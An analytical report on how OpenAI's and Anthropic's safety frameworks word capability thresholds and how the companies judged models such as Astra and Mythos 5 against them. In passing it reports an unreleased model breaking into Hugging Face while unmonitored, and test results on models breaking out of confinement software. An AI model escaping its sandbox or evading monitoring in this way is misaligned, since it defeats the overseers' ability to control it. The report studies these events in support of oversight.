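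But the models described the candidate differently. GPT-5.2 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 described a student with basic knowledge who has trouble with complex reasoning. Grok concentrated on the mistakes the student would make, DeepSeek picked out students whose grade averages were near the pass mark, and MedGemma described no student and worked from the difficulty of the questions. The three models that described a learner's strengths or mistakes gave cut scores of 66% to 68%, and the other two gave about 72%. With only five models this could easily be chance, but it is what one would expect if the picture of the candidate affected the estimates.

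MedGemma's result also shows that a judge can reach a plausible cut score without picturing a borderline candidate, by ranking the questions in order of difficulty and assigning a typical success rate to each rank.

The models' agreement is weaker evidence than agreement among five independent experts would be, because different models learn from much of the same published text. The models also explained their reasoning only after producing the estimates, and an explanation given on request may not describe how a model arrived at its figures. Kassab and colleagues refer to GPT-5.2 in the results but GPT-5.4 in the methods, which makes the comparison hard to repeat.

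Panellists can also agree on average severity but disagree about individual cases. *LLM Judges as Raters* (2026) illustrates this with an audit of models that mark essays. Judged by the reference marks, the most severe model wrongly failed 56% of all the essays. After the researchers corrected its general severity using 100 essays with known marks, it wrongly failed 10% and wrongly passed 16%, so it still misjudged about a quarter of them. Feedback on failure rates might similarly correct a human panel's overall strictness without changing which candidates each member thinks should pass.

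### What helps panellists to share a picture

A written description gives panellists shared words, as the teachers in Giraud and colleagues' studies showed, but it can't do much more if those words don't specify the level of performance. In round 1 of the Canadian exercise, the physicians had read, discussed and practised with an approved description and still differed by up to two units of ability.

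Katz's review of experiments on judgement suggests a reason to describe limits as well as skills. In one set, people who estimated the price of an unfamiliar product mostly counted its features and ignored finer differences between them. If panellists did the same with a descriptor, they would treat "some understanding of fractions" as "understanding of fractions" and imagine a stronger pupil than the drafters intended. A description of a task the pupil would usually fail is harder to misread this way. None of the studies Katz reviews tested this on a real panel, so it remains a reasonable guess.

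It may also help if panellists talk about real candidates. Abdel Ra'oof and colleagues cite advice that judges should describe borderline students they have known, so that the group can reach a consensus before it starts work. Katz reports that, of several psychological accounts of how people estimate probabilities, one fitted the results of several experiments best. On this account, people compare a new case with all the similar cases they remember, not with one typical example. If panellists do this, they will use remembered candidates whether or not the organisers ask them to. Naming these candidates lets colleagues object that one was really a clear pass.

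A shared picture of the borderline candidate depends on panellists having met enough borderline people, and experts who judge AI models have far fewer known cases to draw on. Even experienced physicians may remember different graduates if one works in a large city hospital and the other in a small rural clinic. Panellists can reveal this difference by naming the graduates they have in mind, but that doesn't settle whose graduates should define the standard.

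The third aid is to contrast the borderline candidate with a weaker one. Abdel Ra'oof and colleagues cite a finding that examiners can describe clearly sufficient or clearly insufficient performance much more easily than performance that is just enough. Organisers can therefore start with a candidate who fails and ask what she would need to pass. The Canadian panel compared the minimally competent candidate with an incompetent one. Comparing her with a candidate just below the line would be harder but probably more useful, since a contrast with only a clearly incompetent candidate can leave a wide range of doubtful candidates in between. However, the argument for contrast rests on how people judge, and none of these studies measured its separate effect on a panel.

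Other measures bring cut scores closer together without necessarily changing how panellists picture the borderline candidate. A panellist who sees her colleagues' cut scores can move hers towards theirs. Data on how many candidates answered each question correctly help panellists judge the questions, but the figures usually describe all candidates, not just the borderline ones. *Insights into the Angoff method*, a study of simulated panels, recommends about 15 judges for a reliable cut score on a test of 80 or more questions, and concludes that a second round is redundant unless the judges receive new test data. However, judges can produce a reliable average even if they imagine quite different candidates.

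The choice of materials can also shift a whole panel's judgements in the same direction. In *Experimental Study of Standard Setting Methods for Diagnostic Profiles*, Feldberg had five panels of experts sort profiles of pupils' skills into levels of proficiency. The cut points hardly changed with the number or variety of profiles the panels saw, but they did change with the range of skills those profiles covered. Agreement among panels that see the same materials may therefore partly reflect those materials.

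Feedback is still useful because it exposes cut scores that nobody would accept and panellists who have misunderstood the method. But organisers need other evidence to tell whether it has also produced a shared picture. They could ask each panellist to list three tasks that the borderline candidate would manage and three that she would usually fail, both before any discussion and at the end. After the final round, they could also give the panel new questions without medians or failure rates. Panellists who now imagine the same candidate should still place their bookmarks close together, while those who only moved towards a number should spread out again.

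## What the safety frameworks' definitions say

People who judge AI models against a safety framework have very little text to work from. OpenAI defines each of its capability thresholds in one sentence of a table, and Anthropic's definitions range from one sentence to a few paragraphs. The Canadian physicians disagreed about their borderline candidate even after discussing an approved description of her, so the wording of these much less detailed definitions matters a good deal.

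### How the developers arrange their thresholds

OpenAI's definitions come from version 2 of its Preparedness Framework, published in April 2025. The other main text is version 3.4 of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), which took effect on 8 July. Both versions are likely to be revised soon. OpenAI was already rewriting its framework in August, and UA.News' *Anthropic may soon reach the AI self-improvement threshold*, citing a TechCrunch story, reports that Anthropic is considering an update meant to preserve human control over how it develops its models.

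The 2025 version of OpenAI's framework gives High and Critical the same general meaning in all three of its categories. Capabilities at High "significantly increase existing risk vectors for severe harm", and those at Critical bring a meaningful risk of an unprecedented kind of threat. Each category also has its own definitions of the two levels, much as the National Assessment of Educational Progress (NAEP) has one meaning for Proficient and a separate text for each subject. The first version of the framework also had Low and Medium levels, which OpenAI dropped because they had played no part in its decisions. This fits Perie's advice to have as few levels as the purpose allows.

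Anthropic's policy lists four separate thresholds instead of common levels: known chemical and biological weapons, novel ones, misaligned AI systems in high-stakes settings, and automated research. Elsewhere the company calls the two weapons thresholds CB-1 and CB-2. It explained in 2025 that capability thresholds "do not naturally come grouped in discrete levels".

Google DeepMind calls its thresholds critical capability levels. In the September 2025 version of its framework, a model reaches the level for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons if it gives actors with low to medium resources enough uplift to add expected harm on a severe scale. Because expected harm is probability multiplied by size, an assessor has to estimate how many such actors exist and how likely they are to act, as well as what the model can do. The capability threshold therefore includes a risk threshold.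 A model reaches one of the levels for AI research if it can fully automate the work of any team at Google focused on improving AI, at roughly comparable cost. "Any team" could mean one team or every team, and a much weaker model would meet the first reading.

The European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI, published in July 2025, has the developers that sign it write their own tiers for each systemic risk they identify. They must define the tiers by what models can do, make them measurable, and include at least one tier that the model in question has not reached. Like the Illinois checklist for school descriptors, the code regulates the form of the descriptions and leaves their content to the drafters. Two developers could both comply and still set their tiers at different levels, just as two American states could set different standards for calling a pupil proficient.

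### The definitions sorted into slots

The table breaks the OpenAI and Anthropic definitions into the same parts. Conditions joined by "or" have separate rows. A dash means the definition leaves that part open.

| Definition | Who gets help | Baseline | To do what | Human help left | How broadly | Degree words |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, biological and chemical, High | Novices with a basic relevant background | Unlimited access to the tools of 2021 | Create known threats | The novice | – | meaningful |
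| OpenAI, biological and chemical, Critical (expert) | An expert | – | Develop a novel threat | The expert | One threat | highly dangerous |
| OpenAI, biological and chemical, Critical (model alone) | Nobody | – | Complete the engineering or synthesis cycle of a regulated or novel threat | None | One threat | full |
| OpenAI, cyber, High (operations) | – | "Existing bottlenecks" | Automate whole operations | None within an operation | Reasonably hardened targets | reasonably |
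| OpenAI, cyber, High (vulnerabilities) | – | "Existing bottlenecks" | Automate finding and exploiting flaws | – | Flaws that matter in operations | relevant |
| OpenAI, cyber, Critical (exploits) | Nobody | – | Find unknown flaws and build working exploits | None | Many hardened critical systems, all severity levels | many, hardened |
| OpenAI, cyber, Critical (strategies) | Whoever sets the goal | – | Devise and carry out novel attacks | A high-level goal | Hardened targets | novel, hardened |
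| OpenAI, self-improvement, High | Every OpenAI researcher | The same researchers in 2024 | Work as if each had a skilled assistant | The researchers | The whole company | highly performant |
| OpenAI, self-improvement, Critical (agent) | – | Human research scientists | Do AI research | None | – | superhuman |
| OpenAI, self-improvement, Critical (pace) | The company | Its pace in 2024 | Produce a new model generation in a fifth of the time | None | Several months | sustainably, several |
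| Anthropic, known weapons | People with basic technical backgrounds | – | Create or obtain, and deploy, weapons | Those people | – | significantly, serious |
| Anthropic, novel weapons | A well-resourced team | The best AI models of 2023 | Do without a world-leading specialist | The team | End to end | small number |
| Anthropic, misaligned systems | Nobody | – | Carry out sabotage that raises the odds of catastrophe | None | Systems with access to sensitive assets | extensive, moderate, substantially |
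| Anthropic, AI research (staff) | The company | Its research staff, at up to five times the cost | Replace all its research scientists and engineers | None | All such staff | fully |
| Anthropic, AI research (pace) | The company | The expected pace and the fastest sustained pace without much AI help | Double the rate of progress | – | AI capabilities overall | plausible, substantially |

OpenAI's High threshold for biology and Anthropic's threshold for known weapons are similar, but a model could cross one without crossing the other. Anthropic's threshold refers to people with a basic technical background, such as an undergraduate science or engineering degree. OpenAI requires the background to be relevant, so an engineering graduate might not be a novice in its sense. OpenAI's threshold covers only the creation of a threat, while Anthropic's also includes deploying a weapon with "serious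 potential for catastrophic damages", so a model that helped only with creation would meet OpenAI's wording but not Anthropic's.

The frameworks also use different baselines. OpenAI compares a novice using the model with one using the tools available in 2021, before chatbots were in wide use. Anthropic's definition for known weapons doesn't give a baseline, so one assessor might compare the model with a library and another might compare it with the free chatbots of 2026, and the second would find less added help. For novel weapons, a footnote sets the baseline as the best AI models of 2023.

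"Existing bottlenecks", in OpenAI's High threshold for cyberattacks, can refer to different things over time, as "approaching the standard" can. If one model removes a bottleneck, an equally capable model that appears a year later removes nothing that still exists, so on a literal reading it would not be High. OpenAI presumably doesn't intend this. Its general test for which categories to track is whether existing tools could already cause the same harm, with 2021 as an example date, but the cyber definition has no date.

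*OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework*, a commentary on the 2025 version, raises more concerns about the cyber thresholds than about the others. It notes that cybersecurity is the only category that triggers safeguards against a misaligned model, meaning one that pursues its own harmful ends. Vagueness therefore matters more in this category than in the others.

The frameworks' degree words are open to interpretation, as "some" and "consistently" are in school descriptors. OpenAI's cyber category refers to "reasonably hardened" targets at High and "hardened" targets at Critical, which differ only in degree. "Many" critical systems could mean a large number or a large share, and twenty systems out of a thousand would be a large number but not a large share.

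"Meaningful" is ambiguous because uplift can be measured in more than one way. It could be the difference between the success rates of people using the model and people using baseline tools, or the ratio of the first rate to the second. If one model raises success from 2% to 6%, the difference is only 4 percentage points, but success has tripled. If another raises it from 40% to 50%, the difference is 10 points, but the ratio is only 1.25. Two assessors who agreed on all four figures could still disagree about which model gave meaningful assistance. OpenAI adds that the assistance must be of a kind "that enables them to create" the threat. A strict reader would take this to mean that novices fail without the model and succeed with it, while a lenient one would accept any worthwhile rise in the success rate.

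Anthropic explains more of its vague words, mostly in footnotes. It gives hundreds as an example of a "small number" of specialists, and says a well-resourced team might have millions of dollars and recent PhD graduates from leading programmes. The weapons in question could cause harm comparable to or worse than COVID-19. Most of these are examples, not limits, but they leave readers much less room to disagree than "meaningful" does.

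### Definitions joined by "or"

Four of OpenAI's six definitions join two conditions with a capitalized "OR". If students only had to meet one of the cut scores on the test that requires 30 in algebra and 26 in geometry, a student with 30 in algebra and no marks in geometry would pass, and so would a student with 26 in geometry and none in algebra. Both would be exactly on the border, even though they know entirely different things.

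OpenAI's Critical threshold for biology can also be met in two ways. A model can enable an expert to develop a highly dangerous novel threat, even if the expert has to do all the physical work. Or it can complete an engineering or synthesis cycle through connected equipment without human intervention, even if it helps no expert. In the second case the threat may be a "regulated" one, so it need not be novel, although OpenAI's general definition of Critical involves a new kind of threat. Carrying out the whole cycle without people might itself be the novelty, but the framework does not state this.

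A panel that pictured only a model that helps experts could miss one that crossed the threshold by working alone. If half the panel pictured each kind of model, the average of their judgements would describe neither kind.

The two conditions in the High cyber definition follow the word "including", so they are examples. A model might remove bottlenecks in some other way and still qualify, which means the list can't show where the threshold ends.

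OpenAI gives two indicators for Critical self-improvement, a "leading indicator", which is a superhuman research-scientist agent, and a "lagging indicator", which is a sustained fivefold gain in speed. Its example of the gain is a step like the one from o1 to o3 completed in four weeks, which implies a 2024 baseline of about 20 weeks. The gain must also last for several months, and in the three months it might take to confirm it, the company would have produced about three new generations of models. OpenAI requires safeguards during development at Critical, so a company that waited for the lagging indicator would have them too late. The leading indicator is meant to prevent this, but only the word "superhuman" specifies its threshold.

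Anthropic's models meet its threshold for AI research if they can replace all of the company's research scientists and engineers. The company also meets the threshold if it will "observe or expect" a doubling of its rate of progress. An observed doubling requires a record of past progress, but an expected one requires a forecast, which two careful assessors are more likely to disagree about.

### What a model does alone, for a person and for an organisation

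OpenAI describes its thresholds as things a model might "help someone do" or do on its own. Several of the definitions fit neither description because they concern AI's effect on an entire company.

When a definition describes a model working alone, as both parts of OpenAI's Critical cyber definition do, testing the model resembles an examination. Testers set a task, supply the tools and see whether the model completes it. They need to decide on the tools in advance, because OpenAI's phrase "tool-augmented model" could cover a model with anything from a web browser to a purpose-built attack system.

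A definition based on how much a model helps a person depends on both the model and the person. The same model might greatly raise a novice's success but barely raise an expert's, so testers can't judge whether it meets the definition until they specify the novice. They would have to describe two borderline cases, the weakest model that counts and the person it assists. More capable novices may need less help and so gain less from the model, or they may know enough to use its advice better, and the definitions don't specify which group to choose.

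OpenAI's High threshold for self-improvement seems to describe an individual. A model meets it if it helps the company as much as hiring a "highly performant mid-career research engineer assistant" for each of its researchers would, compared with those researchers in 2024. This is the closest any of OpenAI's definitions comes to a minimally competent candidate, but it differs in two ways. "Highly performant" describes a strong engineer, whereas a threshold should describe the weakest one who would qualify. The definition also compares the model's impact with the engineer's, without requiring the model to have an engineer's abilities. A model that only fixed small errors very quickly might save researchers as much time as a human assistant.

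The measure also depends on the company. If researchers spend most of their time waiting for computing power, even an excellent assistant adds little, so the same model could reach High at a developer with ample computing power and fall short at another. As new researchers join, a smaller share of them have a 2024 baseline at the company to compare with.

Anthropic's doubling criterion is further from describing any single model, because it measures the pace of progress in AI capabilities. In a footnote's example, one year of ordinary progress brings 3 times as much computing power and algorithms that are 3 times as efficient, for a combined ninefold gain. Two such years give 9 × 9 = 81, so doubling the rate means an 81-fold gain in one year. Anthropic warns that doubling the rate of progress differs from doubling researchers' productivity, because twice the input does not necessarily bring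 twice the progress.

OpenAI and Anthropic measure pace differently. OpenAI counts the time between model generations, while Anthropic compares progress in overall capabilities with both the rate it would expect and its fastest rate over at least three generations without significant AI contributions. If they used the same measure, a company moving three times as fast as its old baseline could meet Anthropic's criterion of a doubling but fall well short of OpenAI's fivefold one. Anthropic also requires that research automation plausibly explain much of the doubling and that the trend seem likely to accelerate further.

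In July, Anthropic decided that its threshold isn't met if AI speeds up research but something else slows it down by the same factor. For example, if AI tools double the pace and a chip shortage halves it, progress continues at its old rate (2 × ½ = 1). The tools still provide a large uplift, since progress without them would be half as fast. But Anthropic intends the definition to identify the start of runaway self-improvement, and a steady rate gives little reason to expect that.

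A company can meet a definition of this kind before any of its models does. *Derived from Lagging Indicators* (Zinner, 2026) quotes a November filing in which Anthropic declared the threshold met because of its expected future models and its overall rate of progress. A day earlier, Anthropic had judged that its newest released model did not meet the threshold. Zinner sees no contradiction, because the filing is about where the company's research is going and the earlier judgment is about a single model.

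The threshold for misaligned systems depends on how people use a model as well as on what it can do. Anthropic lists it under the column heading "capability or usage threshold". A system meets this threshold only if people rely on it heavily, it has extensive access to sensitive assets, and it has a "moderate capacity" for independent action and subterfuge. A company could push an unchanged model over the threshold by giving the model more access.

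### Whether the definitions are policy descriptors

The four kinds of performance level descriptor can be used to classify these texts. OpenAI's general definitions of High and Critical are policy descriptors. They use the same wording for every category and state how serious each level is, but include no content that a question writer could use.

The definitions for each category contain more than that, because phrases such as "known biological or chemical threats" and "without human intervention" restrict the content to an identifiable area of skill. The definitions are therefore more than policy descriptors, and are closer to the sentence or two that a drafting committee might write after reading the policy descriptor and before listing any skills. They aren't range descriptors, because none of them describes how a model that has just entered High differs from one that has almost reached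 Critical.

None of the frameworks' definitions is a threshold descriptor. Each states a condition for entering a level, but doesn't describe the weakest model that meets the condition or mention a task that this model would usually fail. The definitions also use "can" without giving a success rate. A model that builds a working exploit in one attempt out of fifty can do it in one sense, but not by the standard of a school test with a 67% criterion.

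Anthropic's definition for novel weapons comes closest to describing a threshold AI. It describes the team, the job and the specialist the team would no longer need, so a biologist could compare a model's contribution with that specialist's. But it doesn't describe the specialist's work in enough detail to show which parts a borderline model could get wrong.

Some definitions give a number instead of a description, such as a fifth of the time, double the rate or five times the cost. These are precise points on a scale, so they are more like cut scores than descriptors. Vague wording does less harm here, since two people with the same measurements can check the arithmetic. But the framework doesn't explain why the multiple should be two rather than three. Standard-setting panels write a description first so that they can answer that sort of question.

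From March 2025, Anthropic's policy included a threshold for a model that could fully automate the work of an entry-level AI researcher. This came closer to describing a newcomer. Managers who hire junior researchers know what they do in their first months, and could have described one who only just earned the job. The current policy has no equivalent, although Anthropic says it may make sense to add earlier thresholds that are easier to measure.

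The frameworks' equivalent of a reporting descriptor is the summary a company publishes after reaching a decision. When OpenAI designated Astra as Critical in September, it restated the definition in plainer, looser language. The framework requires exploits "of all severity levels" in "critical systems", and the summary leaves out both phrases. "Without human intervention" became "without a person guiding each step", which would also fit a model that needs a person at a few steps. OpenAI may have applied the full definition and simplified it only for readers. But anyone who learned what Critical means from the announcement would picture a weaker model than the framework describes.

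### Who writes and approves the wording

For each category, OpenAI staff develop a threat model that describes how severe harm could come about, and they use it to set the capability thresholds. They draw on outside experts and, where they consider it appropriate, on academic researchers, industry bodies and the US government. The Safety Advisory Group reviews and approves the threat models and also decides whether a model has crossed a threshold.

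Anthropic's chief executive and its Responsible Scaling Officer, who is in charge of carrying out the Responsible Scaling Policy, propose changes to the policy. The board approves them after consulting the Long-Term Benefit Trust, an independent body that helps to choose the board. The Responsible Scaling Officer also makes "judgment calls on policy interpretation". The two people who propose the policy's wording also give final approval to the risk reports that discuss whether models have crossed the thresholds.

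NAEP now divides these jobs among its governing board, content experts and the panel. The board has a lot of power, as the 1996 science levels showed, but the people who apply the descriptor cannot rewrite it. Neither developer separates drafters from judges in this way.

One reason to keep the work inside the company is that its staff know the models best. Another is that a detailed threat model could help an attacker if outsiders circulated it. The policies are also largely voluntary, and a developer can reasonably claim the right to decide what it promises. But a licensing board would have trouble defending the result if it let a training school define competence and then judge its own graduates.

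Anthropic has conflict-of-interest rules for the external reviewers of its risk reports. A reviewing organisation may not have a financial interest in Anthropic, and the individuals involved may not have close personal relationships with anyone there. The reviewers comment on the company's reasoning and its assessment of risk. Their listed duties don't include judging whether a threshold is in the right place, though an outsider's view would be most useful on that question.

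The public has even less say in the drafting. Illinois asked parents to comment on draft definitions, whereas Anthropic promises to publish a new version of its policy on or before the day it takes effect. Outsiders may therefore not see the wording until it applies, though they can still influence the next version. Readers of version 3.0 pointed out that compressing "two years of 2018 – 2024 AI progress into a single year" could refer to progress in either capabilities or researchers' productivity, and Anthropic (2026) clarified in April that the phrase refers to capabilities.

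Anthropic has changed its wording often. It added a threshold for AI research in October 2024, split it in two in March 2025, rewrote it in February 2026, clarified it in April and revised it again in July, noting that it had "proven difficult to operationalize". Some of these changes resolved real ambiguities, and each appears in a public log, whereas the 1996 science panel received no such record. But the April and July changes both settled an ambiguity in favour of the reading that is harder to meet, requiring doubled progress rather than doubled researcher productivity, and a visible acceleration rather than a hidden one. Anthropic may have been right each time about what it originally meant, and outsiders could have checked if it had described the weakest model or slowest pace that counts before the question arose.

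## How developers decide that a model has met a verbal definition

When a definition uses words such as "meaningful" and "many" but does not define them, someone at the company has to decide what they mean for a particular model. Outsiders can check that decision only if the company publishes the steps that led to it.

### From test scores to a published verdict

Under the 2025 framework, OpenAI's staff compile the results of the automated tests in a Capabilities Report, which also notes anything that affects how to interpret the scores. The Safety Advisory Group weighs this evidence and may also seek independent opinions. OpenAI wants the decision to reflect "holistic judgment based on the totality of available evidence" rather than any single score.

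OpenAI publishes the definitions, the scope of testing, results in each category and its reasons for releasing a model, though it may shorten or redact them. It keeps the Capabilities Report and the committee's discussions internal, but employees can ask for a summary. The Medical Council of Canada published how much its physicians' judgments differed in each round, but OpenAI does not commit in its framework to publishing similar information about disagreement on its committee.

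The biology results in OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) are the clearest example of indicator tests. The High threshold concerns help for novices. OpenAI hypothesizes that novices are held back mainly by a lack of laboratory skill, especially tacit knowledge, the practical know-how that people seldom write down. It therefore gave Astra four tests of laboratory troubleshooting and compared its scores with experts' scores.

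| Test | Source of the indicative threshold | Threshold | Astra's score | Score with refusals counted as correct |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Virology troubleshooting | About the 80th percentile of 36 virologists | 31% | 55.8% | 63.1% |
| Errors in published protocols | 80th percentile of 19 scientists with PhDs | 54% | 41.4% | 45.4% |
| Tacit knowledge | The experts' most common answers | 80% | 63.3% | 90.0% |
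| Errors in unpublished protocols | 80th percentile of 12 scientists with PhDs | 36.4% | 48.4% | 63.5% |

OpenAI counts refusals as correct because a refusal can hide knowledge. This changes the result only for tacit knowledge, where Astra answered 38 of the 60 questions correctly and refused, or did not fully answer, another 16. Without this rule, it would have needed to answer 10 of those 16 correctly to reach the threshold. It was right on 86% of the questions it answered, so it would probably have reached the threshold unless those 16 were harder.

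These thresholds are less precise than their decimal places suggest. With 12 scientists, the 80th percentile depends on the scores of the third and fourth best. More importantly, all four thresholds are based on experts answering written questions, whereas the definition concerns novices creating a threat. OpenAI concluded only that, as a precaution, it should treat Astra as High, and said that laboratory studies of uplift might change this.

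For Critical, OpenAI used four tests of biological design. It wrote that setting a threshold was difficult for three of them, and chose preliminary figures after internal discussion and a survey of 14 outside experts. Astra missed all four thresholds. For example, it scored 0.40 on predicting how mutations change what a protein does, where the threshold was 0.60. The survey is the closest thing in the card to a standard-setting panel, and 14 experts is an ordinary size for such a panel. But OpenAI did not report how much the experts' answers varied or what kind of model they had in mind.

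OpenAI decided that Astra was below the High level for AI self-improvement, which it defines as an impact like that of giving every researcher a "highly performant" mid-career engineer. One of the tests used 41 real bugs from the company's own research that had taken experienced researchers hours or days to fix. Astra solved 78% of them, which was below the indicative threshold for High.

### Astra and the Critical cyber level

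When OpenAI announced on 7 August 2026 that it could not rule out Critical cyber capabilities in Astra, it had only a few days of preliminary tests and some expert assessments. It gathered more evidence before giving its verdict on 1 September.

A model meets the definition if it satisfies either of two conditions. The exploit condition requires that, without human intervention, it can find unknown flaws and build working exploits "of all severity levels" for many critical systems that are hardened and in real use. The attack condition requires that it can devise and carry out new kinds of attack on hardened targets, given only a high-level goal. OpenAI gave one verdict, reached "all together", and did not state which condition Astra had met. OpenAI's plain-language summary follows the exploit condition, so the company probably relied mainly on that one.

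The strongest evidence comes from tests in which OpenAI's experts had Astra attack a widely used browser and the core of an operating system. The experts supervised for safety and checked results but could not offer ideas or steer the research. Astra received a goal, the source code and standard tools, and could run up to 64 subagents. After 29 hours it had a working attack on the browser, but the experts found that the version they had supplied lacked some of the protections in the public release. They asked Astra to adapt the attack to the public release, which took another 12 hours. Astra needed less than 12 hours to find a way for an ordinary user to gain full control of the operating system.

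Irregular, an outside security laboratory, tested Astra on 226 challenges involving real software and hardware. Astra solved 86, while the earlier GPT-5.6 Sol solved 34. But Irregular saw no successful attack on a fully hardened target, and neither model solved any of the seven hardest challenges.

| Words in the definition | Published evidence | What OpenAI had to judge |
|---|---|---|
| Functional exploits for unknown flaws | Working attacks on a browser and an operating system, and others on phones and databases | Very little |
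| Of all severity levels | Successes include full control of a computer and access to a cloud database without logging in | What "all" requires, since no test sampled flaws by severity |
| Many systems | Two targets described in OpenAI's expert tests, plus Irregular's 86 solved challenges | How many are enough |
| Hardened | The browser's official release and a hardened operating system, but no fully hardened target in Irregular's tests | How well protected a target must be |
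| Critical systems | Widely used software | Whether a browser counts as a critical system |
| Without human intervention | No expert ideas, but experts noticed the missing protections | Whether that counts as help |
| New end-to-end attacks from a high-level goal | 9 of 10 long attack scenarios solved at least once, with 59% average success | What makes a strategy new |

The evidence that Astra can find and exploit unknown flaws is strong, but it is thinner for the words "many" and "critical" in the definition. OpenAI's disaster scenarios include attacks on industrial control systems and international finance, but the successes it described were against browsers, an operating system, phones and databases.

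Irregular's failures don't refute OpenAI's verdict, because they may only reflect weaker elicitation. But if "hardened" meant what Irregular means by "fully hardened", the only evidence for the verdict would come from OpenAI's own two targets. The verdict is easier to defend if "hardened" means ordinary up-to-date protection on a well-defended product.

Benchmark scores could not have settled these questions. Astra scored 100% on ExploitBench, a test of turning known flaws into exploits, but OpenAI suspected that the model remembered some of the flaws. In one case Astra failed to exploit the flaw it had been given, recalled a different one and used that instead. OpenAI then built a version from flaws disclosed after Astra's knowledge cutoff, and Astra found and used two unknown flaws while working on it. OpenAI set a threshold for each biology test, but its account of the cyber tests compares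 Astra with Sol and gives no score that would count as Critical.

Outsiders can therefore tell only that the threshold lies somewhere between Sol, which OpenAI rated High, and Astra. On a test of breaking out of the kinds of software used to confine models, Astra succeeded on 10 of 22 targets and Sol on one, so a model that succeeded on five could fall on either side of the threshold.

GPT-6.1 Terra, released in October, may narrow the gap. Help Net Security's *GPT-6.1 Terra meets OpenAI's Critical cyber threshold* reports that OpenAI still recommends Astra over this much cheaper model for the most complex coding tasks. If Terra is also weaker at hacking, its Critical rating places the threshold lower than Astra's rating alone would. The article's measurements cover professional tasks, coding and scientific computing, so they don't show how much lower. OpenAI documented Terra on 26 October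 in the *Addendum to GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) instead of a separate card.

OpenAI's *GPT‑6 Cyber*, published on 5 November, introduced a specialised model that the company also rated Critical. Business Today's *An AI model that can hack?* reports that the model helped researchers find 81 unknown flaws in the Firefox browser and write exploits for 948 flaws in the Linux kernel, 588 of them previously unknown. These numbers fit "many" better than anything published about Astra, but they cover only two products, whereas the definition asks for many systems. The model was also helping researchers, so the results do not necessarily show that it can find and exploit flaws without them.

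### Treating a model as High

"Cannot rule out" and "treated as High" are both precautionary classifications, in which the company applies a level's requirements because it can't show that the model is below that level. OpenAI's framework allows for this, since the company starts work on safeguards when a model seems likely to cross a threshold, even without a formal decision.

OpenAI has increasingly worked this way. In December 2025 it was planning as though each new model could reach High in cybersecurity, according to Axios' *New OpenAI models likely pose "high" cybersecurity risk, company says* (2025). Its models' scores on a hacking exercise had risen from 27% with GPT-5 in August to 76% with GPT-5.1-Codex-Max in November. In February 2026 it released the first model that it treated as High in cybersecurity. By July it was "treating" all three models in the GPT-5.6 family as High in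 both cybersecurity and biology, according to its *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026).

Applying safeguards when assessors can't rule out that a model meets the definition is a sensible response to an unclear definition. Two assessors who disagree about where "meaningful" assistance begins may still agree that they couldn't defend a claim that a model gives none. A licensing board that fails every doubtful candidate sets its pass mark at the top of the doubtful range, while a developer that safeguards every doubtful model sets its threshold at the bottom, which makes sense if missing a dangerous model is worse than safeguarding a harmless one.

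The lower edge of the band is also vague, and a company can fail to notice that a model has reached it. At OpenAI, the committee decides when a model that may be near Critical needs a deeper investigation. When an unreleased OpenAI model broke into Hugging Face in July, the company was not monitoring it because it had underestimated what the model could do, according to chief scientist Jakub Pachocki in The Next Web's *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach*.

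A precautionary rating can also be mistaken for a finding. In July OpenAI was "treating" Sol as High, but in August it described Sol as "assessed at the High (rather than Critical) threshold". The Astra card likewise begins its section on the framework by saying that Astra "reaches" High in biology, and only later explains that the rating is precautionary. The safeguards may be the same either way, but the two descriptions give readers different impressions of whether Astra helps novices make weapons.

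Doubt about whether a model has met a definition can last more than a year. OpenAI rated ChatGPT Agent High for biological risk in July 2025, and 14 months later its rating for Astra still depended on written test results that laboratory studies might overturn. Once the safeguards are in place, a company has less reason to pay for the slow study that would settle the question.

### Anthropic's verdicts on Mythos 5 and Opus 5.5

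In its June 2026 system card, Anthropic judged that Mythos 5 without safeguards could significantly help well-resourced actors, but that the model had not crossed CB-2, the company's threshold for novel chemical and biological weapons.

These statements are consistent if the threshold depends on replacing a specialist. Under the version of the policy that took effect a month later, a model meets the threshold only if it lets a well-resourced team do without a world-leading expert. A model that let a team finish in one year what would otherwise take three would provide a great deal of uplift, but it would still fall short if the team had to hire the expert for one step in the design. The verdict therefore implies that the threshold model is stronger than Mythos 5, and that Mythos 5 cannot do some part of the expert's work.

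It doesn't show which part Mythos 5 fell short on, or by how much. A model that supplies nine-tenths of an expert's advice might let some teams manage without an expert, while others would still need one. When a model already helps strong teams significantly, "has it crossed the threshold?" and "can we rule out that it has?" may have different answers, so readers need to know which question the company asked to understand a negative verdict.

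Anthropic found no sustained doubling in the pace of AI research when it assessed Opus 5.5 in September. The threshold requires a lasting change in the rate of progress, so a brief burst or a large gain in one researcher's output would not be enough. The model could still have contributed a lot, because under the wording Anthropic adopted in July, gains that another bottleneck cancels out don't count.

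The policy also counts a doubling that the company expects, so a verdict on one model can differ from a verdict on the company, as happened around the November filing that Zinner quotes.

OpenAI and Anthropic handled an incomplete match to their definitions differently. OpenAI accepted a strong match on finding and exploiting flaws, despite weaker evidence on how many systems were at risk. Anthropic treated the expert's irreplaceable contribution as a requirement that large gains elsewhere could not offset. In testing terms, OpenAI let strengths compensate for weaknesses, while Anthropic required a pass on a particular part. The verdicts don't show which company is stricter, because the definitions cover different things.

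### Whether the thresholds moved

When a developer rewrites a definition that its models are close to meeting, it may be correcting a mistake or avoiding a finding that they meet it. OpenAI published a rewrite of its framework in 2025, just before releasing its o3 model. The blogger thezvi compared it with the 2023 version in *OpenAI Preparedness Framework 2.0*. He thought the biological thresholds had become stronger and more sensible, and that the cyber thresholds were "reworded but essentially unchanged".

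Self-improvement is the clearest case of a threshold that became harder to meet. Under the 2023 text, a model was Critical if it could survive and copy itself in the wild, escape the company's security, or do AI research fully autonomously, for example by finding and confirming a way to double computing efficiency. The 2025 text requires a superhuman research agent or a sustained fivefold gain in speed. A model that could do research alone at the level of an ordinary scientist would have met the old definition but might not meet the new one.

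OpenAI separated self-improvement from the ability to survive and replicate because the two involve different risks and need different tests, and it moved replication to a list of capabilities for further research. That explains why OpenAI split the conditions, but not why it made the remaining one more demanding. thezvi also argues that models in April 2025 would already have been close to High in self-improvement if OpenAI had measured the gain from 2021 instead of 2024. He doesn't establish that any model had met the old Critical definition, so although the rewrite raised the threshold, it's unclear whether this kept any particular model below it.

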